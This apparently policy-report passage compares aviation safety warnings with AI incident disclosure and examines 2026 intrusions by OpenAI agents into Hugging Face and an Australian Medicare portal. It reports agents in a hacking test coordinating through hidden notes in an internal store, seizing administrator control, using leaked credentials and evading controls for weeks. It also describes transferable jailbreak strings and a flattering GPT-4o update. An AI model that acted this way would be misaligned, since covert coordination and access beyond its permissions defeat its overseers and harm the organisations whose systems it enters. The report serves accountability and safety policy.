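Developers' test results can be hard for the organisations using their models to apply. OpenAI reported that in one internal test of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A bank using Astra can't assume the model will misbehave in 3.4% of the bank's own tasks, because those tasks differ from OpenAI's. The finding about monitoring may be more useful, since a bank that relies on reading the model's reasoning to catch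 mistakes would know to add another check.

These documents go to the developer's direct customers or onto its website. A hospital that buys a triage tool from a software company may not know which model the tool uses, so it depends on the software company to read the documents and pass on anything important. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam advises companies to review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting obligations, and to consider ways to suspend an AI system's autonomous functions. A hospital could ask its software company for similar terms.

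### A developer's notice, read like a service letter

On 17 September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described three faults that had worsened its Claude models' answers in August and early September. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer documents. It began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change, that share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for computer chips, and sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word.

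The table compares Anthropic's notice with Boeing's 2011 service letter on the MD-11 bearing.

| Question | Boeing, February 2011 | Anthropic, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the fault? | Yes, but not the damage to the lugs | Yes, with technical causes |
| Does it give the severity? | Yes, wrongly: no safety-of-flight condition | Partly: how many requests were affected, but not what harm resulted |
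| Does it identify the affected versions? | Yes | Yes, by model and date, with some uncertainty about the third fault |
| Does it specify an action? | Yes: check for migration and replace unserviceable bearings with the new type | No action to correct past work; it invites feedback |

Anthropic was much more open about what had gone wrong than Boeing had been, but its notice came 43 days after the first fault began, when the company had already corrected most of the problem. Boeing's letter could in principle have prevented later failures, while deployers could use Anthropic's notice mainly to check past outputs. A company that used Sonnet 4 to summarise contracts, for example, could recheck the summaries from the affected dates. The notice did not recommend this, and it gave customers no way to tell which answers had come from the wrong servers.

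The problem also affected customers very unevenly, which the average figures did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic.

Anthropic's explanation for the delay resembles the problem of divided reports in aviation, even though one company held all the complaints. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. The company's own tests missed the decline, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

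Many deployers protect themselves against unexpected changes by choosing a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. The faults here were in the systems that ran the models, so a deployer could have kept the same version throughout August and still received worse answers.

Developers may begin to publish such accounts more regularly. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour and said it would publish similar reports from then on, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

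### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Anthropic could fix its faults without asking customers to do anything, because the models ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. An airline, by contrast, has to bring each aircraft into a hangar to replace a bearing. The developer of a hosted model can correct it for thousands of deployers in a day, but a bad update can reach all of them just as quickly, before anyone has seen how it works in practice.

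When a developer releases a model's weights for download, deployers can run their own copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the old copies or make anyone switch. It may not even know who has them, since people can alter the weights and pass them on under another name. There is no register of an AI model's copies like the national registers of aircraft.

Suppose 1,000 companies have downloaded a faulty model, 60% of them see the developer's warning, and 70% of those install the correction. That would leave 580 companies with the faulty model. The developer would not know which ones, so it could not send them a second warning.

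Downloadable models can also lack protections that a hosted model has. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once it is released openly. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that safety advocates have long worried about models that users can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Downloadable models are no longer all weak. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best ones were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

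However, deployers do benefit from having their own copy of a model. A hospital can test a new version before switching, and its model will not change until it does. If a patient is harmed, investigators can run the same copy again. The developer of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn the version before anyone suspects that it contributed to the harm.

A developer that hosts its model can fix a jailbreak before describing it, but one that has released the weights can reach users it doesn't know only through a public announcement, which attackers will also read. Keeping quiet would leave every user exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently, so that developer should usually publish the remedy and enough information for users to judge its urgency, but not a working attack.

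### When an outsider finds the flaw

Researchers outside the company that built the model are the first to find many faults. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it would eventually print text from its training data, including people's contact details (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, a common practice in software security.

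Outside researchers often have no established procedure for reporting flaws in AI systems. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI is far behind that for software security. They make three proposals. Researchers would follow agreed rules while testing and submit a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and helps the developer reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not just security holes. They would also offer researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. New infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

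AI models often give different answers to the same prompt, so an engineer may fail to reproduce a real flaw and dismiss it too soon. If a prompt causes a dangerous answer in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A standard report form could prevent this common misunderstanding if it included how many attempts the researcher made and on which version of the model.

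The third proposal matters because one flaw can affect several companies' models. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes build on the same downloadable model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used downloadable models to find strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. They then tried the strings on hosted models whose weights they could not see. The strongest version of the attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in more than 80% of cases and on Google's PaLM 2 in 66%, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%.

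A researcher who reported such a flaw only to OpenAI would have left Google's customers exposed. The researcher could not have known in advance that Claude 2 would largely resist the jailbreak, so the safest course would have been to tell every major developer. Today that can mean sending several reports under several sets of rules. A Forum member that receives a report can pass the jailbreak on to the other members but does not have to, and developers outside the Forum would still not be told.

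The main objection to safe harbours is that someone could attack a system and then claim to have been doing research. Rules for testers, such as requiring them to stop once they have shown a flaw and forbidding them to keep other people's data, would answer much of this objection. Bommasani and colleagues also supported safe harbours in their advice to California, because outside evaluators can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. CNA reports that in 2026 developers disclosed some AI agents' escapes from test environments only after independent researchers had found them, which strengthens the case for safe harbours.

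### What public incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, run by academic, industrial and non-profit organisations, is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. People submit news articles, academic papers and findings from official investigations, and editors decide which ones describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, an average of nearly five per incident.

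In one entry, a machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to the database's summary, 24 workers went to hospital, while according to an attached news headline, 54 received treatment. The figures may describe different groups, but a simple search could count the articles as two accidents. Russo and colleagues tested software that suggests which known incident a new report belongs to. It worked considerably better when it compared full descriptions as well as titles, and improved with more training examples. Boeing and the FAA had no similar tool for matching their separate reports on the MD-11 bearing.

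The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that relies more on automation. It collects news articles and uses AI models to select and group those about incidents. It also covers hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Automation lets the monitor follow far more news than human editors could read, but the software can misclassify articles. Neither project can record an event that nobody has written about.

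Press coverage favours events that are visible, surprising or connected to a famous company. A nurse who corrects a triage tool's mistake is unlikely to call a newspaper. If a fault occurs 20 times a year and journalists learn about one case in 100, the first article will take five years on average. Even then, it may name the company but not the model's version, which another deployer would need to know.

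The databases are still useful for finding examples and kinds of failure that designers had not considered. They cannot show which model is safest, because they do not record how often people use each model without trouble. A rise in recorded incidents may also reflect wider use or greater press interest.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Competition law is the most discussed obstacle to sharing warnings. It prohibits rivals from agreeing to raise prices or hold back products, so company lawyers may be wary of any meeting between competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption that would let leading developers coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Critics,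 including Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, have called the request a ruse.

Other lawyers doubt that developers need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors considered whether existing law is enough or whether agencies should give clearer guidance. Meserole asked Congress for such guidance on what security information companies may share. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning their own safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027.

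Much of this dispute concerns agreements to slow down or coordinate new models, which could directly limit competition. Telling a rival that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards does not limit what the rival can sell or charge. The Forum's members have exchanged such information since 2025, with legal protections designed to comply with competition law, so a developer would struggle to use that law to justify withholding a specific warning.

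Trade secrets are a more reasonable concern. A company that warns others about a dangerous new ability also reveals how far its research has progressed, and a full explanation of a fault may expose its training methods. But a rival usually needs to know only which prompt triggers the fault and what happens, and a deployer needs to know which versions are affected and how to protect itself. The Forum also protects companies by limiting how members may use information, though outsiders can't check whether members respect those limits.

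Companies also fear that a warning will be used against them in court or lead to a fine. The Forum argues that members will share less if taking part can legally oblige them to report, and that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses. With only voluntary channels, six rivals could know about a hazard that the government does not know about. A law could instead protect companies when they share warnings but still hold them responsible for the fault. Staying silent is also legally risky, because a harmed customer may later discover that the developer knew about the hazard.

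American legal protections for companies that share warnings are uncertain. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but Congress has been extending it only for short periods, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, in February. In November CNA reported that the law would expire the following month. A new federal council for discussing threats to infrastructure lacks the liability protection that its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The 2015 law was also written for cyberattacks, so even if Congress renewed it permanently, a developer could not safely assume that it covers a warning about a model that skips pages.

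Publishing a flaw can also help people exploit it. Security researchers usually tell the software's developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a developer may block one wording and leave others that have the same effect. It works worst for downloadable weights, because old copies remain vulnerable indefinitely. The danger of publishing an attack does not justify withholding every warning, since a hospital can restrict what a model can do until a correction arrives without knowing the exact prompt that defeats its safeguards.

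## How did warnings travel in the AI incidents of 2026?

In mid-2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into computer systems that their developers had no permission to use. The owners of those systems had not deployed the agents involved, so neither the developers' contracts nor the Frontier Model Forum's agreement entitled the owners to a warning. A developer that discovered an intrusion largely decided for itself whom to tell and how soon.

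The table shows when each party learned of each incident. "Unknown" means that the accounts used to compile the table give no date. The developer may well have sent a notice in those cases.

| Incident | Date of the event | Developer's knowledge | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a government | Notice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July; alerts about related behaviour from 27 June | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July; OpenAI told it of the link on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; any notice from OpenAI unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
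| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September, in the same email | 24 September |
| Intrusions during outside testing (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Intrusion during outside testing (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Intrusion during outside testing (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September |
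| UK AI Security Institute's report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but the institute is itself a government body | Early August |

### Two halves of the Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems earlier that week. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys to other systems. Hugging Face did not know whose model the intruder used. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

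According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company first responded as a customer, asking Hugging Face on 17 July whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test of OpenAI's models' hacking ability and began shutting the test down within six hours, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

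The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the intrusion, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

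OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence within about a day of the alert, while the reports on the MD-11 bearing went unmatched at Boeing and the FAA for years. The evidence was much easier to match this time because a stolen credential is a unique string of characters, so two companies that both have it can be fairly sure they are looking at the same event. It also helped that Hugging Face published before it knew the culprit, because OpenAI then learned that an investigation was under way. But OpenAI might have made the link anyway, since the credentials it found belonged to Hugging Face's users and systems.

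The agents had also used an account on an outside storage service and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on Modal's platform. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its public description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes don't mean public reporting failed, as long as companies date their corrections and don't silently alter claims. This is a good answer to the fear that an early notice will turn out to be wrong.

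### The sightings inside OpenAI

Hugging Face might never have needed to investigate if OpenAI had responded differently to what its staff saw. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The same day, in unrelated research work, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. Its report does not make clear whether the team noticed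 the activity on Hugging Face at the time. If it did, OpenAI had a reason to contact Hugging Face more than six weeks before the intrusion.

The second sighting was on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected an agent probing the research network. Responders worked out that the agents were taking part in a hacking test and were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

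The store failed late on 4 July because the agents' activity overloaded it. Responders investigating on 5 July found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and made changes to prevent a repeat. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which develops Artifactory, about the flaw in the software. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the public internet again.

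Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know on 5 and 6 July that it existed, or realise how significant the agents' communication was. The finding had not reached the people deciding what to do next, much as the cracked lug on the MD-11 dropped out of Boeing's safety case.

The notice to JFrog shows that OpenAI had recognised the software flaw, which it reported within about a day through the software industry's usual private route. It had no comparable routine for handling a report that its own models were cooperating to get around its controls. The software flaw may have acted as one of Turner's decoys, because it was real, OpenAI had a remedy for it, and applying that remedy made restarting the tests seem reasonable.

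OpenAI similarly says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising the behaviour could take expertise from several teams. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It is now writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate and who decides when to stop a test or notify an affected party.

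Hindsight makes the alert of 27 June look clearer than it was. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the staff on call were watching models attempt roughly what researchers had asked, and OpenAI's report does not give the number of similar alerts that came to nothing. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that an unauthorised user had taken control of one of its systems, and its responders knew about the earlier message board finding.

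### The Medicare portal: 54 days unseen and 29 days untold

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched records of its models' activity for other misbehaviour. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and found an intrusion in Australia that had happened more than three weeks before the one at Hugging Face.

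OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When the agent could not get certain figures, it entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". He said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared normal.

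Most accounts date the intrusion to 18 June. OpenAI detected it on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the widely quoted total of 84 days, which seems to count from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and the email arrived early on 10 September, a total of 83 days. For the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and for the remaining 29, OpenAI knew but had not told Australia.

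The two periods have different causes. OpenAI was not looking for this kind of behaviour in June, and Services Australia seems not to have noticed it. Without the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI might not have started the review that found it. Hugging Face's public notice indirectly helped to uncover a separate intrusion.

Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that after the Hugging Face intrusion his company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites, Infobae reports. The incident was public, so Anthropic could do this whether or not OpenAI had also warned it privately.

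### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was necessary because the company was sifting a huge number of records and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. OpenAI also could not test the portal itself without repeating the intrusion, so it had to rely on its own logs.

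But only Services Australia could check the flaw directly, and it confirmed it four days after reading the email, with a weekend in between. In mid-August, OpenAI could have sent a private warning marked as unconfirmed and continued investigating.

The delay also left the portal exposed. For 29 days, OpenAI knew that an outsider could make the server carry out instructions without a password, but the agency that ran the server was unaware of this. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Attackers might take much longer than that to exploit an obscure statistics portal, but a month was still a long time to leave its owner unaware.

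OpenAI missed at least one opportunity to raise the matter in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, about three weeks after the review found the intrusion, but the subject did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage. Altman may not have known about the intrusion. If he didn't, the information had failed to travel upward inside OpenAI, as it had in early July.

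On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. In effect, OpenAI would no longer use the need for validation as a reason to delay private notice.

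OpenAI's other notices show that it could already warn organizations faster. It told JFrog about the software flaw within about a day, and it told Hugging Face about the link on the day OpenAI found it. In both cases OpenAI's staff had an obvious person to call, because JFrog was a supplier and Hugging Face was already investigating, but they had no existing relationship with Services Australia.

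### A warning in the wrong inbox

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 a.m., and Services Australia's cybersecurity staff opened it at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, conceded that the agency could handle the inbox better and said the inbox also received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware.

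The email's content was better than the choice of address. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, read internal files and created a small test file. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it described the matter as a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of messages to that address, and mentioned the intrusion as part of the explanation. Staff sorting the inbox could reasonably have taken the email for another researcher's report of a weak point. Boeing's use of a service letter for the MD-11 bearing had a similar effect, because the format suggested routine business.

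According to Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security teams both worked on the email and used AI to draft parts of it, and people checked the final version. Because both teams were involved, OpenAI cannot blame one careless employee for sending the email to an inbox that staff opened once a day.

The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia began checking the flaw on Monday 14 September, and on the 15th it confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email, as Information Age found in documents that Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the incident in New York on 24 September, Australian time.

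The government was therefore responsible for some of the public's wait. The documents show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the intrusion before the government was ready to. It was reasonable to stay silent for a few days while technicians secured the portal, and the government's delay was small compared with OpenAI's. But the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, which shows that a government also needs someone who can receive such a warning at any hour and knows whom to call. If OpenAI had written to the same inbox on 12 August, the warning might still have taken more than a week to reach senior officials.

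On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour and a framework for reporting such cases. The six did not include the Australian intrusion either. Under the framework, cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication makes sense while a portal still has an open security hole, but the hole is also why the portal's owner needs a fast private warning, and in this case the private warning was slow too.

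OpenAI has since given notice faster at least once. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and receives an alarm if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this allowed it to notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access. The state's premier, Chris Minns, had said that an OpenAI agent entered a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau. The bureau was one of the three other sites Marles mentioned in September, though the later notice may concern a separate incident.

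### What could a shared testing company have passed on?

OpenAI's two intrusions arose from its own research. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed intrusions during outside testing, where another party may learn of a fault first. Anthropic published on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google disclosed around 19 September an intrusion from a test in May, so the public waited between 111 and 141 days, depending on the test date. That is longer than the 98 days for the Medicare portal, but Google could have told the affected organisation privately months before it told the public.

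Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several clients, can see more than any one of them, just as a repair station that works for several airlines can find the same broken part on two of their aircraft. If a mistake in how Irregular set up its computers led to an intrusion, other developers' tests might contain the same mistake, and one message could have prompted all of them to check.

Little is recorded about Irregular's part in the incidents. Dubach reports that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. That does not establish which of the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests Irregular ran, when it learned of each intrusion, or whether it or any developer warned the others. It would be unfair to infer that Irregular kept quiet, because a tester would normally warn its clients privately, and its contracts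 might limit what it could tell one client about another's model.

The dates of those messages would answer much of the question. If Irregular learned of the Google case in May and warned its other clients then, the later disclosures would look like ordinary delays in publication. If the other developers first heard of it from the press, the industry went without a useful warning for weeks or months. Investigators should therefore request records from the tester as well as the developers.

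The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its report in early August, around the same time as Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures. Because the institute runs tests and is part of the government, the government knows about a problem as soon as the institute's staff do, which removes one handover. The institute also has no product of its own to protect when it publishes. Judging how quickly it published requires the date of the underlying event.

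### A warning about a person

British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman over the use of the company's technology in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Tom's Hardware reports. The shooting raises the question of whether a developer should have told the police what a user might do, whereas in the intrusions OpenAI had to tell an organisation what a model had already done.

The most important dates are when OpenAI first had reason to worry about the user and when the police heard from the company. The fact that a lawsuit exists doesn't establish either date. A court would also have to consider what OpenAI's staff could reasonably have concluded from the user's conversations at the time, without knowing about the shooting.

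Speed is also harder to demand when the warning is about a user. A false report can send the police to someone who was writing a crime novel, while warning a government agency about a flaw that doesn't exist wastes a few hours of technicians' time. Suppose a developer's system flags 10,000 conversations a year, and 10 of them come from people who will commit violence. Even a reviewer who dismisses 99% of the harmless ones would leave about 100 innocent people on the list with the 10 dangerous ones. Telling Services Australia about an open server risks no comparable harm, so the excuse for caution is much weaker there.

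### Which laws required a report?

Australia had no law requiring OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. Companies decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' Czech account, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

It is less clear whether the intrusion itself was a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. By November, Head Topics was reporting that the agent had not broken any current law. But no court had tested the question, and the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

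California's reporting law was already in force, but it probably did not cover the Medicare case, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. It probably did not cover the Hugging Face case either, for the same reasons, unless its clause on models that deceive their developer applied. The agents avoided OpenAI's controls for weeks, but a lawyer could argue either side of whether acting unseen counts as deception.

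The EU's rules are no easier to apply. OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office if the Hugging Face intrusion counted as a serious incident, for example because of serious harm to property. An internal prototype carried out most of the intrusion, which complicates the argument that OpenAI had to report it, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The public record does not show whether OpenAI filed a report in either place. The only known report to an authority about the intrusion came from the victim.

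Australia has gone furthest in responding to the late notice. The Albanese government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The government repeated that OpenAI's disclosure had been inadequate but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

The review's third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review set no rule or start date, though some news reports described immediate notification as already compulsory. Albanese said national AI standards due by the end of the year would specify how companies must notify the government. The government also plans a regulator with power to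 evaluate models and impose penalties, and officials are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of intrusions by their agents.

A reporting deadline would have shortened the Medicare delay by less than the public anger suggests. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of learning about the intrusion, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, 57 days after the intrusion instead of 83. With a 15-day limit, it would have waited up to 69 days. No deadline that starts when the developer learns of an intrusion could have shortened the first 54 days. A strict one could even lengthen the time before discovery, because a company can avoid having to report by not searching its old records.

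The Australian government seems aware of this risk, since it expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. It could also require developers to monitor their agents during tests and keep searchable records. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it still had the records from June and, after the Hugging Face incident, had a reason to read them.

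## Which aviation practices would work for AI?

Aviation's safety practices rely on physical parts. They assume that someone can identify which part failed, which aircraft carry the same part and which company must replace it. A mechanic could measure a broken MD-11 bearing in the hangar, and a laboratory could study it years later. OpenAI, by contrast, found the Medicare intrusion only in its stored records.

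### How AI models differ from aircraft

| Aircraft | AI models | What becomes harder | What becomes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts have numbers | Faults are patterns of behaviour without a part number | Recognising that two reports describe the same fault | Searching exact digital records, such as the model's version |
| Designs change slowly | Developers often change a model or the software around it | Studying the version that caused the harm | Correcting a hosted model for every customer at once |
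| A cracked part stays cracked | A fault may appear in only some attempts | Confirming a report | Repeating the same task on many copies |
| A few manufacturers supply licensed airlines | A few leading developers supply very many deployers, most of them unlicensed | Finding and warning everyone affected | Contacting a hosted model's customers through their accounts |
| Describing a crack rarely helps anyone cause one | Describing a fault can show attackers how to trigger it | Publishing detailed notices | Nothing obvious |

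A developer that still has the same version of a model can easily repeat a task until a rare fault appears, but nobody could repeat 20 years of MD-11 flights to find one.

The cause of an AI incident can still be hard to find. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI suspected a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. If that is right, an investigator would not have found a single fault equivalent to a cracked part in an aircraft.

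The next table lists what six practices would require. Aviation already has confidential reporting and independent investigators. It has only partly adopted the other four, and the gaps helped hide the MD-11's fault.

| Practice | Developers | Deployers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared register with one case number per hazard | Report faults with the exact version, and search the register before closing a case | Report what the system did and what it had access to | Pay for an operator and make agencies use common fields |
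| Severity judged by someone other than the developer | Hand over the evidence as well as the conclusion | Describe the likely consequences in their own work | Appoint qualified assessors |
| Notices that state the worst credible outcome | Include it in every safety notice | Compare it with the access they have given the system | Set a standard format and protect sensitive details |
| Duty to answer | Reply to outside reports and track replies to their own notices | Say whether they are affected and what they will do | Answer the reports they receive and check a sample of replies |
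| Confidential reports with protection from penalty | Let staff report without retaliation | Do the same | Choose a recipient that cannot punish, and write the protection into law |
| Investigator separate from the regulator | Keep logs and old versions, and give access to them | Keep their own logs | Create a body that can demand evidence |

### One case number per hazard

A shared register would have addressed the simplest failure in the MD-11 case, which was that nobody compared Boeing's reports with the FAA's. Staff would have opened a numbered case when the first report of a broken bearing race arrived, and added each later report to it.

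Someone must first decide what each number in an AI register refers to. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model. A register could avoid much of this difficulty by giving each hazard one number and listing every event under it. Readers could then see, for example, that an agent misuses passwords and that it has done so 40 times.

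Matching reports would be harder than in aviation because two deployers may describe the same behaviour in different words. Software could suggest matches, but people would have to check them. If the register has 1,000 open cases and the software wrongly matches a report to 1% of them, each new report will produce about ten false matches to check. Mistakenly combining two faults could be worse than missing a match, because a repair for one might close the case for both. The register's operator should keep every original report and be able to split a case that was wrongly combined.

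Secrecy can also remove the details needed to match related cases. Financial firms report trading failures confidentially to their regulators, so public AI incident databases miss them, according to Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025). Their paper, *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, proposes a partly public database that only regulators could add to. It would express volumes and prices as percentages and leave out dates and times, so that readers could not work out a firm's trading strategy. These precautions suit the study of long-term patterns, but if two agents begin to misbehave the morning after the same update, the date may be the best clue that the cases are related. The database's operator could keep the dates for matching and hide them from other readers. The paper tests the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents, which cannot show whether regulators would contribute.

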